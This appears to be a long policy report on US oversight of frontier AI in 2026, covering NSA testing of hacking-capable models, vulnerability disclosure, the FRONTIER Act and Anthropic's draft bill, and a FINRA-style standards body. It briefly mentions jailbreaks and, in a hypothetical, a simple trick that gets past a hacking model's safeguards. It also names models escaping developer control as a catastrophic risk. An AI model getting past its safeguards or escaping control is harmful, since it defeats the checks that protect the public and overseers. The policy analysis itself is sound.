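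That month, the White House told developers that the programme excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Because nobody can add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded, a 30-day preview helps less with these models than with models on a company's servers, but a check before release matters more.

The government has also reportedly asked American developers to let its agencies test new models before Britain's AI Security Institute does. Wanting to go first is understandable, since the companies are American. But if the request means that the British institute gets a model much later, it removes one of the few testers that do not answer to the US president.

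Since then the intelligence agencies have become more central. The White House released a second order and an industry accord on 29 September. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes the vice president's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Days after the order, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

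### The civilian testers lose ground

Until the summer, the main federal tester was CAISI, the small centre in the Commerce Department that later examined Fable 5's safeguards. It tested models under voluntary agreements with developers and published some of its results. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI at the start of May.

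The centre was already in trouble. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. In May the department deleted the web page about the new agreements without explanation. The next director, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to SC Media.

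On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Gizmodo's summary of the report links the instruction to fears that people could misuse models like Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help attackers. But CAISI had also published warnings about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and American businesses could use these warnings when choosing software. The *CAISI Letter* (2026), which the Republican senator Ted Budd sent to two White House officials, makes this point. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and asked the administration to let CAISI keep working alongside it and to publish what it could.

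CAISI still exists under a longer name, abbreviated CAISSI. In October the renamed centre joined the NSA and CISA in issuing guidance on AI incidents, as NSA (2026) announced. Later that month Scale AI, a data and testing company, published a benchmark for chemistry risks through a partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a tool to help agencies judge models. The benchmark is useful, but publishing a test is different from publishing what the government found about a particular model.

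The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Three agencies formally share responsibility for the benchmark, but the NSA is probably the only one with both the hacking expertise and the staff.

### The tester is also a user

The NSA was using Mythos well before it began reviewing models. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the NSA had access in April 2026, when CISA did not. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, was blacklisting Anthropic at the time.

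The NSA's known uses of Mythos are partly defensive. In June Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. According to an official cited by Defense One (2026), Warner had misunderstood, and the agency had attacked its own side's networks in an exercise to find their weak points.

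Current and former officials told the New York Times that the agency was also testing how well Mythos could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Defense One. They called the work experimental and did not describe an actual attack. This use is not defensive, however, because finding weaknesses is the first stage of breaking in.

The NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, also heads Cyber Command, the military force that carries out cyberattacks. According to The Decoder, Rudd set up a joint task force on running commercial AI models on the most highly classified networks. A Cyber Command officer leads the task force, and the NSA's AI Security Center supplies most of its technical expertise. Rudd therefore decides whether a model is dangerous enough for early government access and is also responsible for putting such models to use.

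Spying on foreign governments is the NSA's lawful job, and using a better tool to do it is not in itself an abuse. But the tool gives the agency a conflict of interest when it judges new models. Suppose a new model finds a flaw in a router that both a Chinese ministry and several American hospitals use. The NSA should tell the manufacturer at once to protect the hospitals, but keeping quiet would help it spy on the ministry. Delaying the model's release to partners would also help, because they might find the same flaw and fix it.

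### Whether to disclose a flaw or keep it

The US government has a procedure for this choice, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. ("Equities" here means agencies' interests in a decision.) A version has existed since 2010, and the White House published the current charter in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known submits it to a secretariat, which informs the other agencies involved. A board with representatives from ten departments and agencies then weighs how widely people use the software, how much harm the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it, and how useful it would be for intelligence or law enforcement. If the representatives can't reach a consensus, they vote. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it reviews the decision each year.

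The NSA runs the secretariat. It does not control the vote, but it handles the paperwork for a process that mostly restrains the NSA.

EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing, is the best-known example of what can go wrong. It let an attacker take over a computer without the user clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and that some officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough that they should tell Microsoft. The agency finally told Microsoft after learning that the tool had leaked. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool.

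On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, which used EternalBlue to spread by itself between computers, locking files and demanding payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted roughly a third of the National Health Service's hospital trusts. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea.

The NSA was not solely to blame, since a fix had been available for two months and most victims had not installed it. Earlier disclosure would have given them years to do so, but some hospitals would probably still have been running old software. The tool also reportedly produced a great deal of valuable intelligence. The strongest lesson is about theft, because the decision to keep the flaw secret depended on the NSA's ability to protect it, and the NSA failed to. The Congressional Research Service raises the same worry about the new scheme, since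 federal systems that hold sensitive details of models and cyber threats become targets.

### Does the process cover what AI finds?

The charter applies to new flaws however an agency finds them. If an NSA analyst runs Mythos on a copy of Windows and it finds an unknown flaw, the NSA should submit it just as if a person had found it. But the executive order does not mention the process, and several gaps could matter.

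First, under the charter, nondisclosure agreements with private companies can limit what the government may reveal. The order calls for nondisclosure requirements in the testing framework, presumably to protect the developer's secrets. Depending on their wording, which only the parties can check, these requirements could also prevent the government from telling a software manufacturer about a flaw.

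The process also deals with flaws one at a time. A report that Senator Ron Wyden's office released in early 2025 shows that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, ten of which it had reviewed in earlier years. The report does not include the number of flaws the government kept secret. Mythos can find thousands of serious flaws. An interagency board cannot debate each of these, so it would have to decide most of them by a general rule.

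A bigger gap is that the process covers flaws but not the ability to find them. An agency with a strong hacking model has less need to stockpile flaws. It can wait until it has a target, use the model to find a flaw that afternoon, and submit the flaw to the board while planning the operation. The process also may not cover jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's own safeguards. The charter was written for weaknesses in ordinary software, and an agency might not regard a jailbreak as something to submit.

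AI should nevertheless make the board more inclined to disclose flaws. The usual argument for keeping a flaw secret is that nobody else is likely to find it, but rival models, one of them Chinese, could also find the flaws in Amazon's report. If several models can find a flaw, keeping it secret mostly leaves Americans exposed to anyone else who uses one to look for it.

The clearinghouse could make this easier. The charter exempts flaws that researchers find and intend to disclose quickly, so a flaw that enters the clearinghouse could go straight to the manufacturer. But neither the order nor the charter requires the NSA to send the clearinghouse what it finds in testing. The White House has also launched Gold Eagle, an effort to coordinate AI-powered cyber defence, which The Next Web describes as the companion to the testing framework.

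### The case for giving the job to the NSA

Judging how well a model can hack takes skilled hackers, and the government has few outside the NSA. The NSA's hackers also know which methods foreign spies use and which systems those spies have already entered. A tester without that knowledge might dismiss the very skill an enemy lacks. The agency also defends classified networks, so it can use a worrying test result to improve defences the same day. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access (Defense One, *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026). He wanted the Commerce Department to have a role too.

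This is a strong case for having the NSA take part, but a weaker one for putting it in charge. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes how CAISI's predecessor brought together experts from the NSA, the Energy Department, the National Institutes of Health and other agencies to test models. A civilian office ran that group. The order instead leaves the final determination to an intelligence agency, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out. NIST, the standards institute to which CAISI belongs, is among the bodies that the lead agencies only consult.

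A civilian gatekeeper doesn't keep spy agencies away from a model. The NSA's British counterparts have said they got access to Mythos through the AI Security Institute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But the institute that tests the model is at least separate from the agencies that use it, so somebody outside those agencies knows what they received.

The NSA's history is another reason to doubt it as a judge of commercial technology. In 2006 NIST approved a method the NSA had promoted for generating the random numbers that encryption needs. A year later, two Microsoft researchers showed that the method's designer could have built in a hidden way to predict its output. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done this, and NIST withdrew the method. This damaged trust in NIST, which had accepted help from an agency with a second motive.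 Foreign customers might similarly wonder whether NSA testing makes a model safer for them or only helps the NSA understand it better.

In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's main defensive branch into a separate agency. He did not, and the NSA later merged much of its defensive and offensive work. Its leaders argued, correctly, that attackers and defenders learn from each other. That argument works best where the goals of offense and defense agree, as they do for the NSA's own networks. It does not help when a hospital and an adversary use the same flawed software, because fixing the flaw would protect the hospital but also close a way into the adversary's systems.

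### Logs, audits and people who speak up

Leaving the NSA in place and watching it more closely would be quicker than building a new institution. Davidson and colleagues want several parties to monitor how anyone uses dangerous capabilities. A spy agency would first have to log who ran the model, on what target, under what authority, and with what result.

Logs do catch some abuses. In a 2013 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the NSA's inspector general listed 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which employees had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems. On their first day with access, one employee searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. A routine review of the records found the searches four days later. But the review caught one employee breaking the agency's rules. If the director had ordered the search, the reviewers would have been checking their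 own boss.

Someone outside the agency has to be able to read the log, or at least confirm that it is complete. Developers are badly placed to do this because the government will not show them classified targets. The agency could deposit regular hashes of its log with a congressional committee or a court, so that an investigator who later obtained the log could detect any deletion or change.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, could do some of the checking. It does not answer to the president, and it has staff who can examine technical programmes. But it might not get the records it needs. It can normally sue an agency that refuses to hand over records, but not when the records concern activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence. An audit that avoided individual operations would be easier to get. The GAO could count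 the models received, the flaws found in testing and the flaws sent to the equities board, and measure how long each manufacturer waited for a warning.

Intelligence agencies already have to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", but that duty can achieve little by itself. If the official's correction of Warner's remark about Mythos is right, Warner, one of the best-informed members of Congress, left a conversation with the NSA's director badly mistaken about what had happened. Quarterly written reports that cover the same measures each time, and technical staff with the clearances to question them, would work better. Congress would also have to require them by law, since a president can quickly withdraw an executive order.

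Whistleblowers can report problems that the figures don't show. An intelligence employee may take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who passes it on towards the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint about the president's dealings with Ukraine. The complaint became public within weeks, largely because the inspector general told the committees that it existed. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of the inspectors general on whom such channels depend, including the Pentagon's. The whistleblower bill that Asterisk praised includes a route to federal court for employees who suffer retaliation, but intelligence employees have no clear equivalent.

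Contracts can also limit how agencies use a model. Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a new AI contract for the spy agencies would bar them from using the model on Americans' data, and that the White House wanted other companies to agree to similar terms. This would help limit the worst domestic abuses, but as with Anthropic's terms, the supplier may be unable to check whether the agencies comply.

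### How the scheme does on the two tests

The scheme does rather badly on the release test. Major developers have agreed to take part, and early access gives the government time to prepare its own networks and warn companies that run critical infrastructure. But developers can decline, open-weight models are exempt, and the benchmark covers only hacking, so the review might not flag a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Even if the tests go as planned, the scheme doesn't give the government the power to stop a release. The government could send another export-control letter, but that would have all the same problems as the first.

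The review does worse on the capture test. NSPM-11 encourages agencies to use the strongest models, and nothing public separates testing them from using them. The equities process gives some protection against agencies hoarding software flaws, but it has the gaps described above and the president can rewrite it. The government helps choose which companies get early access, using criteria outsiders cannot see, so it could favour its friends without anyone being able to prove it. The NSA, Cyber Command and the Director of National Intelligence all answer to the president, which makes them poor checks on one another.

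There is no public evidence that the NSA has misused a model it received for testing, and its known access to Mythos came through separate arrangements with Anthropic. But the framework is secret and CAISI's reports are on hold, so any misuse would probably not be publicly known. A statutory deadline for reporting flaws found in testing, with the GAO counting the exceptions, would partly fix this lack of visibility without moving any testers out of the NSA.

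## Two US bills on private verifiers and the power to stop a model

Under Executive Order 14409, the main tester of hacking models also uses them, and nobody can order a developer to withhold one. Two bills written in 2026 would assign the checking to private organisations and give the Commerce Department the legal power to stop a model.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the main AI safety bill before Congress. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July. Anthropic wrote the other bill as a discussion draft for a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. The bills differ on how closely the government should control the private evaluators, and on whether Commerce may stop a model on its own authority or has to persuade a judge.

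### From voluntary certificates to compulsory checks

The idea of private verification draws heavily on Dean Ball's 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Ball proposed that the government license private bodies to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over what customers did with their models. The government could revoke a negligent certifier's licence. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, had described a similar "regulatory market" in 2019.

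Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Soon after the Illinois legislature passed the bill, Obernolte and Trahan released a long discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act. The draft adopted the Illinois audit requirement and expanded it dramatically, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft.

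Unlike Ball's plan, it would require the largest developers to take part, and it would protect the verifier, rather than the developer, from lawsuits.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

Section 2 of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer's duties grow with its size, measured over the previous three years.

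- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model by the time it releases it. It must also tell Commerce within 72 hours of learning of a critical safety incident, such as the theft of weights.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it did (section 4).
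- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also retain an independent verification organisation, or IVO (section 5).

An auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass its audit every year. An IVO judges whether the plan and the company's practices are good enough.

Section 3(f) lets Commerce raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Training methods keep getting cheaper, so a small company could eventually build a dangerous model without having to hire a verifier. The bill's emergency orders would still apply to that company, but only if its model had passed the computing threshold.

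### How the verifiers work

An organisation that wants to be an IVO applies to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Section 3(c) requires it to submit a plan that describes its tests, its staff and how it would get a developer to fix problems. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Grounds for revoking the licence include obsolete methods, departures from the plan, and verified models that turn out not to be safe enough. In the last case, an IVO can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, but the developer ignored it.

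The bill is vaguer about how IVOs are paid. Section 4(c) forbids any payment to the annual auditors that depends on the result, but the bill has no matching ban for IVOs and leaves their funding and conflicts of interest to regulation. The developer chooses its IVO from the licensed ones and presumably pays it.

Section 5(e) requires the developer to give the IVO access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else it reasonably needs. The developer can impose security rules, but only narrow ones that protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO must describe any serious limit on its access in its report. The bill doesn't require a test of every model before release, so early warning depends on the methods in the IVO's plan.

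The IVO sends its reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the company cannot soften the text first. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any problems, and the IVO has another seven to judge whether that is adequate. The public gets a redacted copy. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days of reaching that conclusion.

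The standard for "adequate" is odd because Section 2 defines acceptable risk mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier staffed by security engineers would have to estimate a model's economic value, and a very useful model could pass despite a considerable chance of disaster.

A developer can also release a model over its IVO's objections, and no clause directly penalises the developer for rejecting the IVO's recommended fixes. The Secretary of Commerce decides whether to stop the model.

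### Emergency orders

Section 8 lets the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come about in one of a few ways, including help with a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack, and escape from human control.

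An order runs in two stages.

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts 45 days at most.
- A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times with a new finding each time.

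The developer can ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order. Commerce runs the hearing, has to show that adequate evidence supports the order, and must decide within 30 days. The federal district court in Washington can review the order only after it becomes final. The court can set the order aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", meaning roughly that the Secretary lacked a reasoned basis for it, but does not decide afresh whether the model is dangerous.

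Orders can also cover retrained copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. A company that violates an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully can go to prison for ten years.

Covering internal use fills a gap. A developer can do a lot of harm, or lose control of a system, without releasing anything, and the current federal testing programme covers only models headed for release. Section 4(g) also requires large developers to send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use, normally every three months.

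### Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would need no licence. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, they would register with the Commerce Department and could certify their own fitness for the work, and the department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. The draft is firmer than the FRONTIER Act on one point, the payment of evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that a developer may pay its evaluator, but the payment may not depend on the result.

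The harm threshold uses the same figures as the FRONTIER Act. The danger must be foreseeable and imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. An evaluator that sees an imminent risk must report it to Commerce within 72 hours.

Commerce would then have to petition a federal court to stop the model and make its own detailed case, separate from anything the evaluator had found. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, so a judge would have to form an independent view of what the model can do. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft does not also require the judge to consider the harm of not blocking it.

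Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the court's role in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He called the power to halt a model substantial and said it "should be guarded against abuse". He compared the procedure to the urgent court orders available in occupational safety and accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

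Hashim says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including company security, failures to contain a model, and AI that automates AI research. He sees the rest as a company protecting itself after being targeted by a capricious executive. That is probably right, but a firm that went through the June shutdown has good reason to want a judge involved.

### The release test: a discovery two weeks before launch

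Suppose one of the largest developers plans to release a model on the 15th of the month. On the 1st, the developer's evaluator finds that the model can break into water utilities' control systems without human help, and that a simple trick gets past the model's safeguards.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that considers the risk imminent must refer the matter to the Secretary by the 4th. Two weeks' notice should not prevent this, because the definition covers an "impending" risk as well as a present one. The Secretary could give the company a few days to repair its safeguards and still serve a provisional order before the launch. The order could be partial, banning public release but letting the utilities' own security teams use the model to find their weak points. It would lapse about six weeks later, and Commerce would need a proper written finding by then.

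If the IVO instead thinks the problem is serious but not imminent, its supplemental report would be due by the 8th, the company's reply by the 15th and the IVO's opinion on that reply by the 22nd. The company could release the model during this exchange. Much therefore depends on how the verifier interprets "imminent", and a verifier that wants to keep its client has a reason to decide that the problem is not imminent.

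Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would also hear of the finding by the 4th, and would have 11 days to understand it, petition a court and win. This is possible because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders, which freeze a situation until a full hearing, within a day or so. Mowshowitz notes that under the occupational safety law in Cimino's comparison, the government can get one without notifying the other side. But Commerce would have to prove a technical claim about a model it may never have used, and its main witness would be an evaluator the company had chosen. If the judge was unconvinced or needed more time, the release would go ahead.

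Wrongly blocking a model loses its developer some weeks of sales, but a wrongly released model may be impossible to recall. Mowshowitz therefore argues that the government should take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He adds that a court can weigh ordinary dangers, such as workplace hazards, against benefits, whereas an AI disaster might be permanent. The FRONTIER Act handles this clearly better than the other bill, and better than any law in force in the United States.

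### The capture test: an official with a grudge

Now suppose the model is harmless, or no more dangerous than its rivals, and the company's chief executive has criticised the president. Suppose also that an official wants the model offline while a company friendlier to the president launches its own.

Under the FRONTIER Act, that official needs the Secretary of Commerce to stop a model. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and must consult them, but doesn't need their agreement. The Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without any technical assessment. If the Secretary states in writing that the danger is too imminent to give notice, the order stops the model the same day. The company can demand a hearing, but an officer chosen by the Secretary may conduct it. No court can intervene during this period, and section 8(h) requires publication only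 of final orders.

So a Secretary acting in bad faith could take a competitor's model off the market for up to 45 days and then let the order lapse. If the order never became final, an ordinary lawsuit over it might never be possible. By comparison, the shutdown of Fable 5 in June lasted less than three weeks.

Section 8(k)(7) lets courts hear claims that the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. It does not clearly cover a claim that a particular order was punishment for speech, the claim on which Anthropic won against the Pentagon in California. A judge might read the clause broadly enough to include that claim, because courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress has barred constitutional claims altogether. A company making it would still spend much of the 45 days arguing over whether the court could hear it.

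The bill has some protections that the June letter lacked. Congress must get a copy of every order within three days, with the reasons for skipping any notice. Each order must state the criteria for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company meets them. In June, officials could not agree on what the criteria were. The Secretary also can't issue a second provisional order against the same use without materially different facts. To keep the model down for longer, the Secretary would need a written finding that could survive in court. The Pentagon's four-page memorandum on Anthropic did not survive before Judge Lin.

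Section 8(a)(3) still leaves some room for rationing, because it allows an order to apply to particular people, purposes or channels of access. That is useful when defenders need a model that criminals should not have, but a Secretary could also use it to let friendly companies keep a product that their competitors had lost.

Anthropic's draft protects a company much better against an official with a grudge. The official would have to petition a judge who owes Commerce no deference, and without evidence the petition would probably fail while the model stayed online. The attempt would also leave a court record. Even a threat to file would be less effective, since the company could expect a fair hearing before it lost anything.

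An official might avoid both procedures by using some other law. Section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act makes emergency orders the only way for any part of the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other attempt would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue at once. An export-control letter that repeated the reasons given in June would apparently fall under this ban. But the ban covers only restrictions based on that kind of risk, so an official could cite foreign access or supply-chain risk instead, and the company would have to prove the real reason.

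According to Stanciuc, Anthropic's draft also bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino said that the blocking power would not replace export controls or the government's other national security authorities. If Cimino is right, the court procedure would give little protection to a company in Anthropic's position, because Commerce could ignore the court and send another letter.

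The two approaches would combine well. Mowshowitz would like a formal mechanism for taking a model down at once, which the developer can "quickly" challenge in court. An amendment to the FRONTIER Act could achieve this by letting the Washington court review provisional orders from the first day, while keeping them in force as the judge reads the evidence. A dangerous model would stay offline during the review, and a vindictive Secretary could keep a model down for days instead of weeks.

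### Whether paid auditors compete to be lenient

The standard objection to private verification is that companies will hire whoever gives them the least trouble. Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI said of Anthropic's draft that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Credit-rating agencies are a precedent. Before 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the top ratings proved worthless.

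*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required some factories to hire private firms to measure their pollution. Under this arrangement, auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and re-tested some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution. Similar changes might help less with AI, because a judgment about a company's safety framework is harder to repeat than a smokestack reading.

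Neither bill assigns evaluators at random or pays them from a common fund. The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on the licence. The Under Secretary can order a fresh assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings (section 5(h)), much as the researchers re-tested readings, and the Government Accountability Office must report every year on whether the IVOs are really independent (section 7). *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the June draft, compares the design with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the auditing of company accounts after the Enron scandal. It also warns that verification could drift into box-ticking without a minimum standard. Anthropic's draft sets no such standard and has no licence that evaluators could lose, so Bullock's objection applies fully to it.

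Liability could also discipline IVOs, but the FRONTIER Act would mostly remove it. Under section 5(q), victims of a disaster could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the rules would not be liable even then. The protection is presumably there because no small organisation would take the job if one missed flaw could bankrupt it. LawAI's proposal to have insurers do the assessing would keep the discipline of liability.

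Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal framework of its kind and sees a competitive market of verifiers as a strength. Competition could produce better tests if the government rewarded accuracy, but developers have no particular reason to reward it when choosing a verifier. A better argument for private verifiers is that the government has few testers of its own, and those at the NSA can use what they find for purposes other than oversight.

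### What the government may do with the findings

As far as their published provisions go, neither bill gives a government agency the weights or a right to run the model. This is fairly plain in the FRONTIER Act, under which IVOs examine the systems and Commerce receives reports. This blocks two of the four routes to capture (using the model and taking the weights) more firmly than the NSA's 30-day preview does.

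Section 5(n) gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General the unredacted reports and supporting materials on request. For a hacking model, those materials could include working attacks on common software. To protect such information from outsiders, the bill requires Commerce to set up secure handling and protect trade secrets, limits access to incident and risk reports to staff with a specific need, and exempts the assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests. But no clause limits what the government may do with the information. Commerce could tell the NSA about a flaw, and nothing in the bill would oblige either of them to tell the software's manufacturer.

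Two other provisions have a similar effect. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes any "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so a verifier has no duty to consider what a spy agency might do with a model. And a developer that supplies a model in confidence for national security reasons can delay its public report, as long as Commerce gets a copy. The public might not learn about a model made for the intelligence agencies for years.

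The verifiers could also leak what they learn to the government. The bill requires them to be independent of the AI industry but doesn't mention independence from the government. A security firm that also sold hacking tools to an intelligence agency might qualify for a licence, unless the regulations excluded it. Small additions to the bill could bar such contracts and require verifiers to promptly disclose flaws to whoever can fix them.

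### The states, Amodei's plan and the prospects in Congress

Both bills would override, or preempt, many state laws on frontier AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because it displaced so much state law. That draft's preemption clause would have lasted three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, whereas Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act has no end date. Section 9 covers safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, so it would cancel the Illinois audits, but it leaves states free to pass laws on subjects such as child protection.

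The sponsors defend the bill on grounds of consistency. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, praised the bill's uniform standards in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. A developer can't easily run one safety programme for Illinois and another for New York, and a single strong standard might well protect people better.

State officials are among the few overseers who don't answer to the president. The FRONTIER Act keeps a role for them by letting state attorneys general receive the verifiers' reports and sue developers that break the rules. But if the federal Attorney General sues over the same violations, the state's case stops until the federal one ends. An administration that wanted to protect a friendly company could therefore file a weak suit and let it drag on.

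Anthropic's draft would take more power from the states. It would also prevent their legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, Hashim reports. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, objected that a law that overrides state rules should at least create a federal system that can change with the technology. In June, Anthropic had called for "surgical" preemption, according to Constantin. After the leak, Cimino conceded that the draft's wording was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

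Amodei went well beyond the draft a month later. His November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside the labs could notice a dangerous capability months before a launch, which would have made the two-week scramble in the invented case unnecessary. Power over training is also power over a company's future products, so it needs at least as much protection against a hostile official as power over releases does. Axios reported that David Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the big developers.

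Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent H.R. 9925 to two committees the day it was introduced, and Anthropic's text was still a discussion draft in October. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, are working on a competing bill, which Semafor described in September as the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Its text was not public then. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". If it covers only those risks, it would not apply to the hacking models that set off the debate.

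## An independent body for testing frontier models

Both bills give the power to act against a dangerous model to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will. Several heads of AI companies would prefer a permanent testing body with its own staff and money. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version on 14 July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Two weeks earlier, the Supreme Court had made it much harder for Congress to make any federal regulator independent of the president.

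### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that almost every firm selling securities to the American public has to join. It writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. Members fund it through fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises FINRA, approves its rules and examines it regularly. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

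According to FINRA, its board has 22 seats. Eleven belong to public members with no material business ties to a broker, ten to the industry, and one to the chief executive.

Thomas (2026) points out in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Congress has used similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. They suit fields where companies know far more than officials do and the technology changes faster than a federal agency can write rules. They can also pay more than federal agencies. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn.

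FINRA has critics on the left and the right. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, accepts a narrow role for bodies like FINRA but says they can't replace public oversight. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) mentions the conservative criticism that such bodies form an "administrative state inside the administrative state", but supports the model for AI because it is fast.

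### What Hassabis would copy

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a Standards Body that the federal government would oversee and the industry would mostly fund. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.

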